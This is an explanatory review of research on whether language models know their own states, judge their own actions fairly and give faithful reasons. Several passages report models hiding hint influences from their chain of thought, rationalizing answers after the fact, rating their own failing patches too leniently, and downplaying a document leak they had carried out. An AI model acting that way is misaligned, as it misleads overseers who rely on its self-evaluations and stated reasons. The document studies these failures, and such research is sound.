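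With longer passages, models are inconsistent at telling their own writing from that of people or other models. Lindsey reviews three earlier studies. In one, models had some ability to do this and became very good at it after extra training. Another found mixed results, with some models clearly better than chance. A third found no consistent recognition, because models asked to pick out their own answer picked the one they judged best.

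### How often models notice

In the best-known experiment with concept injection, Lindsey told models about the technique and asked whether they detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition ruled out cases where a model inferred the injection from its own text, for example by noticing that it was talking about oceans. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Ordinary released models never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

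That 20 percent depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. Successful replies may also include invented details. If a model correctly reports a thought about shouting and adds that it feels overly intense, the experiment verifies only that the thought was about shouting.

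In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can detect more than its replies show. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation and stopped before asking the model about the injection. They had fixed the text of that exchange in advance, so the text contained no evidence of the injection, and only the stored activations differed. They then measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes".

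With a plain question, an injection raised that probability from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The researchers then added a document explaining how a transformer can use its earlier activations, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With these additions, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 percent after an injection and 0.8 percent without one. An experimenter who sampled a few replies to the plain question would have seen only denials and might have concluded that the model had no access to its earlier activations.

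Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the activations of intermediate layers into word probabilities. The probability of "yes" approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply. One possible reason for the drop is that training has taught models to deny having inner states. To support this, the team cites work by Macar and colleagues on another model, Gemma 3 27B. Suppressing the internal patterns associated with refusals raised that model's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 percent.

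The effect of the explanatory document is unclear, however. When asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, Qwen did best with meaningless filler text of the same length, answering correctly 84 percent of the time, averaged over trials with and without an injection. Guessing would give 50 percent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. So whether a model detects an injection with one prompt is weak evidence of what it could report with another.

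### Is it introspection or a disturbance?

A model might detect that something unusual has happened in its activations without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald tested this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) by repeating the injected-thought experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its usable replies but named the right concept in only 13.9 percent. For Llama, the figures were 31.7 and 12.9 percent. Neither model reported an injection in its control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

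When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and almost three quarters of those times it said "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3 percent. If the models could partly read an injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "waves" for "ocean".

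Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the name of the injected concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. In Qwen this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, and identification gained more than detection at every layer. Without an injection, neither model claimed to have detected one, even with the strange word in its own turn. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess its content by other means, and they compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may be aware that something is going on in their minds but have to invent the details.

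Their control questions also weaken the evidence for detection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. At some layers it distinguished the two, but injection also made it agree with absurd claims there. In one such setting, it reported 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it said in 16.3 percent of usable replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than that, and Lederman and Mahowald consider the effect genuine at those layers.

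An online analysis titled *Introspection or entropy?* goes further, arguing that injection simply makes models less sure of their answers. When asked whether it detects an injected thought, a model normally says no very confidently. If an injection weakens every strong preference between yes and no, it will sometimes change this answer to yes without the model noticing anything. The analysis tested 14 open-weight models and found that injection also pushed them towards yes on questions such as whether the Earth is flat.

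Lindsey had checked for this and found that injection did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. But counting answers can miss a shift towards yes. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" determines which is more probable. Suppose an injection adds 3 to this difference. If the difference starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from about 0.005 to 0.09 percent, which is too small a change to show up in a count of answers. If it starts at −1, the same increase takes the probability from 27 to 88 percent. *Introspection or entropy?* therefore compared the scores instead. Averaged over the 14 models, the shift towards yes was almost the same for the question about injected thoughts as for the factual questions.

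The models behind that average differed widely, with some shifting much more on the question about injections and others much more on the facts. Results were more uniform in a second test from the same analysis, in which each model answered a yes-or-no question about one named concept, such as oceans, while either that concept or a very different one was injected. None of the 14 models was significantly more inclined to say yes when the concept matched. The analysis suggests that when a model names the right concept in the original experiment, it does so because the vector is still active and makes the word more probable.

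Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid part of this objection because they removed the vector before asking. Their Qwen model also correctly identified some concepts from a shuffled, numbered list. It nearly always recognized programming but never recognized bread or cats. The probabilities of answers to clear factual questions barely changed, but the point about starting values applies here too, because the researchers measured changes in probability. For questions the model often gets wrong, the probabilities shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions they shifted more than for the question about injection. The researchers accept that information about a concept can survive in the activations and influence an answer without the model recognizing it as an injected thought. According to their summary, *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that models that report injections cannot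 reliably tell them apart from matching changes to the input text.

The prefilling experiment is less open to these objections than the question about injected thoughts. If injection only made models less certain, injecting any concept should make Opus 4.1 less sure that "bread" was an accident, but Lindsey compared the matching concept with unrelated ones and still found a difference. All 14 open-weight models failed much the same comparison, though they were weaker models doing a different task. Lindsey's result supports a narrow kind of self-knowledge, in which a model can sometimes tell whether a word fits what it was about to say. But when the injection led Opus 4.1 to accept "bread" as its own, the model did not identify the true cause, a vector that Lindsey had added, and instead made up a story to explain the word.

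## Does having acted change a model's judgement of the act?

When a user asks an agent whether it was reasonable to delete a database, the agent sees the deletion command in its own earlier turn. It might judge the same command more harshly if it appeared in someone else's message. If so, its verdict depends partly on the fact that it acted, and is weaker evidence about whether the deletion was reasonable than it seems. Researchers have looked for this effect with essays, multiple-choice answers and computer code.

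### An essay about Vladimir Putin

In many cognitive dissonance experiments, people wrote essays against their own views and then stated their opinions. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave GPT-4o a similar task. In separate conversations, it wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and, as a control, 50 about the normal distribution. The prompt told GPT-4o that it could choose freely which kind of essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. GPT-4o then rated Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. The researchers presented the ratings as an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to answer from its broad knowledge rather than from the essay.

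The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essay. They were 1.04 standard deviations above the overall average after a favourable essay, at the average after the control, and 1.03 below it after a hostile essay. These differences are much larger than those in comparable experiments on people.

A page of praise for Putin makes further praise more likely whoever wrote it, so a model could produce this result without any attachment to its own essay. Lehr and colleagues tested this possibility in a second experiment with 900 conversations. Half of the prompts offered a free choice of essay, as before, and the other half ordered GPT-4o to write one kind. They reasoned that if the essay's text alone shaped the ratings, offering a choice would make no difference.

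| Average rating of Putin (standard deviations) | Ordered to write the essay | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Essay in favour of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Essay on the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Essay against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o was following orders and 2.32 when it had an apparent choice. About three quarters of the gap was present without any choice, which fits the simpler explanation. To find out whether GPT-4o had just written better essays when it could choose, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

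Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o shows a functional counterpart of a human self, though they don't claim that it is conscious. But the wording about choice is also in the model's context, so a model that predicts what the writer of the essay would say next should respond to it, just as Bem's observers considered how much money a student had received.

The replication with nearly 5,000 people also weakens the comparison with humans. It found no effect of free choice on attitude change, although Lehr and colleagues treat that effect as characteristic of people. GPT-4o's training text presumably contains many accounts of the older experiments, so it may have reproduced the result psychologists reported rather than the way people behave.

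Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) replied to the study in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first experiment three times, adding conditions in which the user supplied the essay. In all three versions, the ratings followed the slant of the essay whether GPT-4o or the user had provided it. They did not repeat the experiment on choice, but they pointed out that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's output dramatically. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance. They also argued that new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

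Cummins and colleagues showed that a model's ratings can shift even when the model did not write the essay. They go further and argue that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, because all of it enters the same context. But that context also includes markers, added by the software, that show where each speaker's turn begins. Experiments can test whether these markers affect a model's judgement.

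### Keeping an answer because it is one's own

A better test of ownership shows a model the same answer twice and changes only whose answer it is said to be. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did this with several models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google. Gemma chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt repeated the question and asked for a final answer. It either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx", so Gemma had no record of it.

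The second prompt also described advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The advice could agree or disagree with Gemma's first answer, or it too could be replaced by "xx". The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its answer and stated accuracy. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent of the time when it was visible. When given opposing advice, it changed 85.0 percent of hidden answers and 39.2 percent of visible ones. Without any advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing its answer also raised the probability Gemma assigned to it by 0.21 on average. People show a similar tendency, called choice-supportive bias, to think better of an option because they chose it.

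Gemma's first answer came from the same question and parameters that it used the second time, so seeing the letter added no information about the city and was no good reason for more confidence. But having a "b" in the context might still have made another "b" more likely.

To test whether seeing the letter was enough to cause the effect, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. If it was, Gemma should still have changed its answer less often when the letter was visible. Instead, it changed its answer 31.3 percent of the time with the letter hidden and 33.2 percent with it visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. At least for these questions, the letter influenced Gemma only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own answer.

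The result is surprising because another model's answer should have been more useful to Gemma than its own earlier one. Another model might have information about Ban Pa Sak that Gemma lacks, while Gemma's earlier answer only reflects what Gemma could work out again. A model of similar size should also be about as reliable as Gemma, so there was little reason for Gemma to give its answer less weight.

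Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether Gemma was simply copying its first answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answers 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its real answers, so it was using the question. To test whether text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the parameters, they invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was in the context as well as the answer. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the answer was visible (17.2 percent of the time) than when it was hidden (33.2 percent).

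The same model also reacted too strongly to disagreement. If a model gives its answer a probability of p, and an adviser who is right with probability a chooses the other option, then by Bayes' rule the new probability should be p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]. If p is 0.8 and a is 0.6, the result is about 0.73, a drop of 0.07. With its first answer hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as the rule requires. Kumaran and colleagues also found both tendencies in GPT-4o. A model asked about its last action may therefore defend it too firmly or abandon it too readily, depending on whether the question sounds like criticism.

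### Agreeing with a position it never held

Gemma had actually given the answers it was defending. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested whether an answer falsely attributed to a model has the same effect. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, to be answered on a scale from 1 to 7. After measuring each model's preferred answer, they presented the dilemma again and attributed one of the other six answers to the model, the user or another AI. The model's original answer was not in the context. Wang and Koch counted the model as adopting the attributed answer if it now gave that answer a higher probability than its original one.

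GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 91 percent of the time when the prompt described it as GPT-4o's own previous answer, 44 percent when the prompt attributed it to the user and 17 percent when the prompt attributed it to another AI. The prompt for a model's own answer could be as simple as "Note that your previous answer was X". For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 80, 61 and 49 percent. The difference in adoption rate between the model's own answer and another AI's was much smaller in the five models Wang and Koch class as newer, ranging from 27 percentage points in Qwen-3.7-Max to 5 in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 adopted its supposed earlier answer only 12 percent of the time.

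Wang and Koch's models often accepted the claim about their past. They had no record to check, whereas Wu's models could look up their real choice. When nothing in the transcript contradicts a statement about what a model did, the model can treat it as true.

Wang and Koch tested prompts with and without "your" and "Note that" on four of the models, and they attribute the effect mainly to "your". The pooled results support this, but the models differ. Qwen-3.7-Max adopted the planted answer 35.8 percent of the time with "your" alone and 10.0 percent with neither phrase. GPT-4o often adopted it only when the prompt had both phrases (80.6 percent, compared with 24.2 percent for "your" alone and 13.3 percent for "Note that" alone). The wording made little difference to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini.

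A model could also keep favouring an answer it had adopted in this way. When Wang and Koch restated the planted answer and added an argument for the model's original one, GPT-4o still preferred the planted answer in 26 percent of the cases where it had adopted it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 47 percent. The source the prompt had named no longer made a difference at this stage, so ownership seems to have influenced whether a model adopted the answer but not how likely it was to keep it.

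### Rating code after writing it

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, to rate the same action in different parts of a conversation. The tasks ranged from answering ethical questions to handling email. Their clearest evidence comes from code, because automatic tests can show whether a patch (a proposed change to a program) works.

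The patches were attempts to fix problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that mistakes would be common enough to study. Models rated the correctness of each patch from 0 to 10, either in the same response in which they wrote it or in their next turn. For comparison, they also rated the patch in a new context, where it appeared in a user's message without a stated author.

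Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests is rated higher than a randomly chosen patch that fails them, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. When models rated their own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the new context, 0.92 one turn later and 0.89 in the same turn.

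The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. General leniency, such as adding one point to every rating, would have left the order of the patches, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The ratings of working patches may have risen less partly because they were already high and had little room to rise on a scale that ends at 10.

The AUROC of 0.99 also shows that the model could recognize its own failures. It had the same patch and the same parameters in each case, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why it did worse in the original conversation. But 0.99 is remarkably high for judging difficult code without running it, and other sets of problems may well give lower figures, so the comparison between contexts is more informative than the exact values.

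When a model rated patches that it had not written, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even though the software had placed them in an earlier assistant turn, so placement alone did not cause the drop. Similarly, in comparisons between many pairs of models, ratings rose most when the same model had written and rated the patch. Models are therefore unlikely to be simply treating a request in a user's message as a call for harsher criticism, since they would then have judged other models' patches more harshly in user messages too.

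The pattern is less consistent outside code. In a set of computer-use scenarios that the rating models had not produced, ratings still shifted when an action appeared to be the model's own. For essays written by others, the average change in harmfulness ratings ranged from 0.74 points more lenient in Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher in Gemma 3 27B. The most extreme cases came from a simulation in which models could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context but 0 after it had carried out the leak. Large reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

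Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the security risk of a patch, and found no consistent change in the bias. Longer reasoning seemed to weaken the bias in some cases, and they suggest this happened because the extra text made the patch look less like something the model would have written.

Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect either. In the new context, prompts that named the model itself or another model as the author usually produced average ratings within half a point of each other. Two differences may explain why a few words about ownership mattered much more in the experiments on latitudes and moral dilemmas. First, "your previous answer was 6" gives the model an answer to repeat, whereas "you wrote this patch" doesn't include the author's opinion of the patch. Second, the model can examine the patch, while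 a moral dilemma has no correct answer and Gemma could not look up a latitude.

### Why would a model favour what it has done?

A model could learn this habit from human writing, in which people usually stay consistent and defend their choices. A model trained on such text may learn to agree with whatever the current speaker appears to have said before, even if a researcher made it up. Kumaran and colleagues similarly attribute Gemma's behaviour to a drive for self-consistency. Learned consistency would explain why Gemma held on to an answer only when the prompt described that answer as Gemma's own, and why GPT-4o so readily accepted an invented moral position. It may also explain the effect of apparent choice on GPT-4o's ratings of Putin, since people more readily stand by essays they chose to write than essays they were told to write.

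The code results fit this explanation less well, because the rating model was mostly not lenient towards other models' patches. If the explanation were right, it should have been, since a patch in an assistant turn looks like the rating model's own work whichever model wrote it.

Familiarity could account for that difference. Khullar and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text with low perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model. A model's own output is among the least surprising text to it, so this preference would favour its own patches over those from other models.

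However, the patch contained the same words in the new context, where the model that wrote it judged it accurately, so the effect of familiarity must depend on where the patch appears. The patch may be more predictable when it follows the original request in an assistant turn than when it appears in a user's message. A model might also use that predictability to recognize the patch as its own, much as Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to do with the prefilled word "bread", and then defend it because it has learned to be consistent. This combination fits the code results best, but Khullar and colleagues did not test the mechanism directly.

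Familiarity explains little of what the other experiments found. Gemma received the same letter whether the prompt attributed it to Gemma or to another model, and Wang and Koch planted answers that the models had not preferred.

Developers may also strengthen the pull toward consistency by training a model to act as a single, coherent assistant. They reward it for keeping track of a task and following through on earlier decisions, and they usually give it a name. Khullar and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that training models to behave like coherent agents can distort the models' evaluations.

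Research on how models respond to their own names provides some indirect evidence. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran about 20,000 queries on four widely used models. In word-association tasks, the models overwhelmingly matched positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, this preference disappeared when the researchers used a programming interface that didn't include the model's identity, and returned when they added it. The preference depended on the character the prompt assigned to the model. But favouring a name is different from favouring an action. The evidence also doesn't clearly show whether the preference comes from assistant training or from imitating people,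 because loyalty to one's own side is common in human writing.

Wang and Koch found that newer models show less of the pull when the answers are invented, even though developers increasingly train models to work as agents. This suggests that assistant training does not simply make the pull stronger. Wang and Koch connect the improvement with efforts to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what users say. Newer models may just be more sceptical of claims about a past they cannot see. That scepticism would not help them judge a patch they did write, so GPT-5.4's low rate of agreement with invented answers gives little reason to expect it to rate its own code fairly.

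Researchers could test whether the bias reflects consistency learned from human text or an effect of assistant training by giving the same transcripts to a model trained only to predict text and to the assistant built from it. A similar bias in both would point to human text, while a bias only in the assistant would point to assistant training. All the models in these experiments had already been through assistant training.

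## Are the reasons a model gives the reasons it acted on?

A model that rates its own patch too highly could still be right about why it wrote the patch that way. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that produced the output. They can check a patch by running automatic tests, but no such test exists for faithfulness, so they look for cases where they already know part of what caused the output.

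Most of these studies examine the chain of thought a model writes before it answers, rather than an explanation a user requests afterwards. The chain of thought is in the context when the model answers, so it can affect the answer, while a later explanation cannot. Findings about the chain of thought are still relevant to later explanations, because a model that leaves an influence out of its reasoning may reread that reasoning later and repeat the omission. But a direct question could also prompt the model to mention something it had no need to write down while working, or to invent a reason that its chain of thought never contained.

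### Planting a cue

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask the question again, adding a sentence that says a professor favours B, which is wrong. If the model now answers B, the added sentence probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the professor's influence. They repeat this with many questions and calculate the disclosure rate, which is the share of changed answers for which the model acknowledged that influence.

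Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an opinion credited to an authority. The features shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When training by reward taught models to exploit hints more often, they still acknowledged doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

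Young extended the test to twelve open-weight reasoning models, which answered 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the kinds of hint, the rate across all models was lowest, at 35.5 percent, for those that appealed to consistency with a previous answer. Gemma and GPT-4o strongly favored answers that a prompt described as their own, and Young's result suggests that models often don't mention this kind of influence in their reasoning.

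The rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That is too little to explain the gap between 39.7 and 89.9 percent, but it could account for smaller differences between models. The type of hint can matter more. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A helpful hint presumably agrees with the rest of the model's reasoning, so the model has less reason to discuss it.

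An explanation that leaves out the cue can also be accurate. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the models chose the wrong option close to 90 percent of the time when a sentence said that an expert had settled on it, and about 22 percent of the time without that sentence. Up to about a quarter of the wrong answers given with the sentence might therefore have been the same without it.

### What reaches the user

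Reasoning models write a chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where the same twelve models had chosen the wrong option the hint suggested. In 55.4 percent of cases, such words appeared only in the chain of thought. In 32.4 percent they appeared in both texts, in 11.8 percent in neither, and in 0.5 percent only in the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in its chain of thought in 93.0 percent of its 819 cases and never in its answers.

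A keyword is weak evidence that a model acknowledged an influence. Young's list includes "source" and "pattern", which also occur in ordinary reasoning and could appear at many points in a chain of thought of several thousand tokens. Eftekharizadeh read every keyword match by hand and found that 6 of 41 in one model were false positives, all from questions about a specialist. A model that leaves the hint out of its answer also hasn't denied being influenced by it, because it was asked to answer a multiple-choice question, not to say what influenced it.

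The difference between the two texts matters when the software removes the chain of thought before the user asks the model to explain its answer. The model can then read the hint and its answer, but not the reasoning in which it discussed the hint.

All these hints appear openly in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that models' reasoning scored as more faithful with explicit cues than with implicit ones in all 22 comparisons. Tests with explicit hints may therefore overstate how faithfully models report subtler influences.

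### The same answer to opposite questions

The order of two names in a question can be one of those subtler influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in separate conversations. The correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

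Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It pointed out that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that the two places are too far apart for "south of" to mean much, and answered no again, this time incorrectly. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200. Someone who saw only one of these chains of thought might find nothing wrong with it.

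The team collected ten answers to each question in 4,834 pairs. It counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across similar questions, and its errors had to match that lean. These conditions exclude many errors that come from chance or ignorance.

| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful |
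|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest figure represents two pairs. It rose slightly when the team let Claude 3.7 Sonnet think for longer, because the model made up reasons for its answers to some questions it had previously declined for lack of information. When the team collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76 percent of the pairs still met the criteria, so some of those models' cases are probably noise.

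Arcuschin and colleagues call this implicit post-hoc rationalization. In their account, the form of the question biases the model towards an answer, and the model then writes reasoning that supports that answer before stating it.

They acknowledge another possible explanation, that different wording makes a model recall different facts. A model asked whether one film came out later than another might recall a later date for the first film because the question suggests one. It would then reason correctly from a wrong date, and that date would be its real reason for the answer.

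But the team points out that models changed their facts in systematic ways, and that this bias was partly detectable in the activations before the reasoning began. Neither point is decisive. A question that suggests a later date would also produce systematic changes, and information that researchers can detect in the activations may not have produced the answer. Gemini's answers about the river are harder to explain by recall, because both times it placed the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina, and changed only its standard for "south of".

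### Does the conclusion come first?

If models often settle on an answer before they reason, their initial confidence should affect the reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) tested this in three small models by measuring the probability each model gave each option before it wrote any reasoning. When Mistral-7B was already confident about a common-sense question, its reasoning was shorter, supported its first choice more often, and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives. Easy questions would produce much of this pattern anyway, but the model also tended to keep wrong answers it was confident in.

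Reasoning made more difference on mathematical problems, where it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.7 to 34.3 percent. On the common-sense questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 71.1 to 69.0 percent. A chain of thought may therefore help the model reach its answer on one kind of task, but mostly justify an answer it already favored on another.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied reasoning before an action rather than an answer. Qwen3-8B read a group conversation and decided whether to speak, for example to correct a factual error, or stay silent. Without reasoning, it spoke at 98.9 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that rate was 23.2 percent, but the model also missed more of the moments when it should have spoken.

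Part of this effect came from the mere presence of a reasoning passage. When Mendi and Bent replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3 percent of decisions changed, and when they kept only the first half of the reasoning, 27.7 percent changed. The content of the reasoning therefore had a modest effect of its own.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision only slightly better than a classifier that saw only the conversation. By the end, the probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 0.976. The decision seems to have formed late, although the probe could also have been detecting a conclusion the model had just written down.

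The same problem affects the test of the model's stated reasons. Each conversation contained one of five kinds of gap, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. In 89 cases, the model's reasoning named a different kind of gap from the real one. Before the reasoning began, a probe's guess matched the real gap in 34.8 percent of these cases and the stated gap in 25.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. After the reasoning, the probe's guess matched the real gap in 20.2 percent and the stated gap in 40.4 percent.

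So the activations came to match the stated reason only after the model had written it, and the probe may just have been detecting that text. The reason may still be true, since the model wrote it before deciding and could have been influenced by it. If the model had acted first and explained itself afterwards, a reason that formed during the writing would have come too late to affect the action.

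However, the evidence for this timing is weak. In a version of the model that Mendi and Bent had trained to decide more accurately, the probe matched the stated reason in 51.2 percent of cases both before and after the reasoning. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people who independently sorted 120 of the stated reasons agreed on only 38.3 percent of them.

### Carrying the one

After adding 36 and 59, Claude explains that it carried the one, but Anthropic found two parallel paths. One might narrow the sum to somewhere from 90 to 97, while the other works out that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, which leaves only 95.

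The schoolbook method also gives 95, so checking the answer could not have exposed the mismatch. A planted cue would not have helped either, because the explanation described the wrong calculation rather than leaving out an outside influence. The researchers could tell only because they had traced the calculation inside the model, much as researchers who inject a concept know what they added.

Showing how to carry the one is still a good way to convince someone that 95 is correct. A person asked "how did you get that?" may take the question as a request to justify the answer, and a model trained on human explanations could easily do the same. The explanation is wrong only as a description of what the model did, but someone trying to find out why the model acted as it did needs that description to be accurate.

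### Explaining a mistake

When a model has made a mistake, its explanation can sound especially candid. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked the models to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously, and the weaker models usually took him for an adult. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model what had led to its choices.

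DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. A word beginning with "stereotyp" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, compared with 18 of 96 for Claude Fable 5 and 2 of 114 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek V4 also opened 108 of its explanations by thanking the user. Yet when the models saw the texts without information about their origin, DeepSeek V4 matched only 23 percent correctly, below the 33 percent expected from guessing, while reporting an average confidence of 88 percent. Claude Fable 5 matched 94 percent correctly.

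Lee concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as an account of how the model reached its judgements. The figures support the narrower claim that admitting mistakes fluently is not evidence of good judgement. DeepSeek V4 had more mistakes to explain than Claude Fable 5, but GPT-4o made about as many as DeepSeek V4 and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. DeepSeek V4's diagnosis may be right, since taking a formal writer for an adult looks very much like stereotyping. But once the correct matches were revealed, any reader could have reached the same diagnosis by comparing them with the wrong ones, so it did not require any access to how the model had chosen. The study also used only three texts, and a keyword count cannot show whether a model that mentioned stereotypes was describing its own behaviour.

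Lee's data could support a more direct test. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94 to 69 percent when the prompt said that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", so the label evidently caused some of its errors, much as a planted cue would. A researcher could check whether Claude's explanations from those sessions mention the label, but Lee counted only stereotyping, blame and thanks.

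### When an explanation leaves out a cause

The label could have influenced those explanations even if none of them mentioned it, like the expert's opinion in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7 percent of its explanations when it had resisted the suggestion, but in only 3.1 percent when it had followed it. The model was therefore able to mention the expert when explaining itself. Perhaps it did so less often after following the suggestion because agreeing with an expert calls for less comment than disagreeing.

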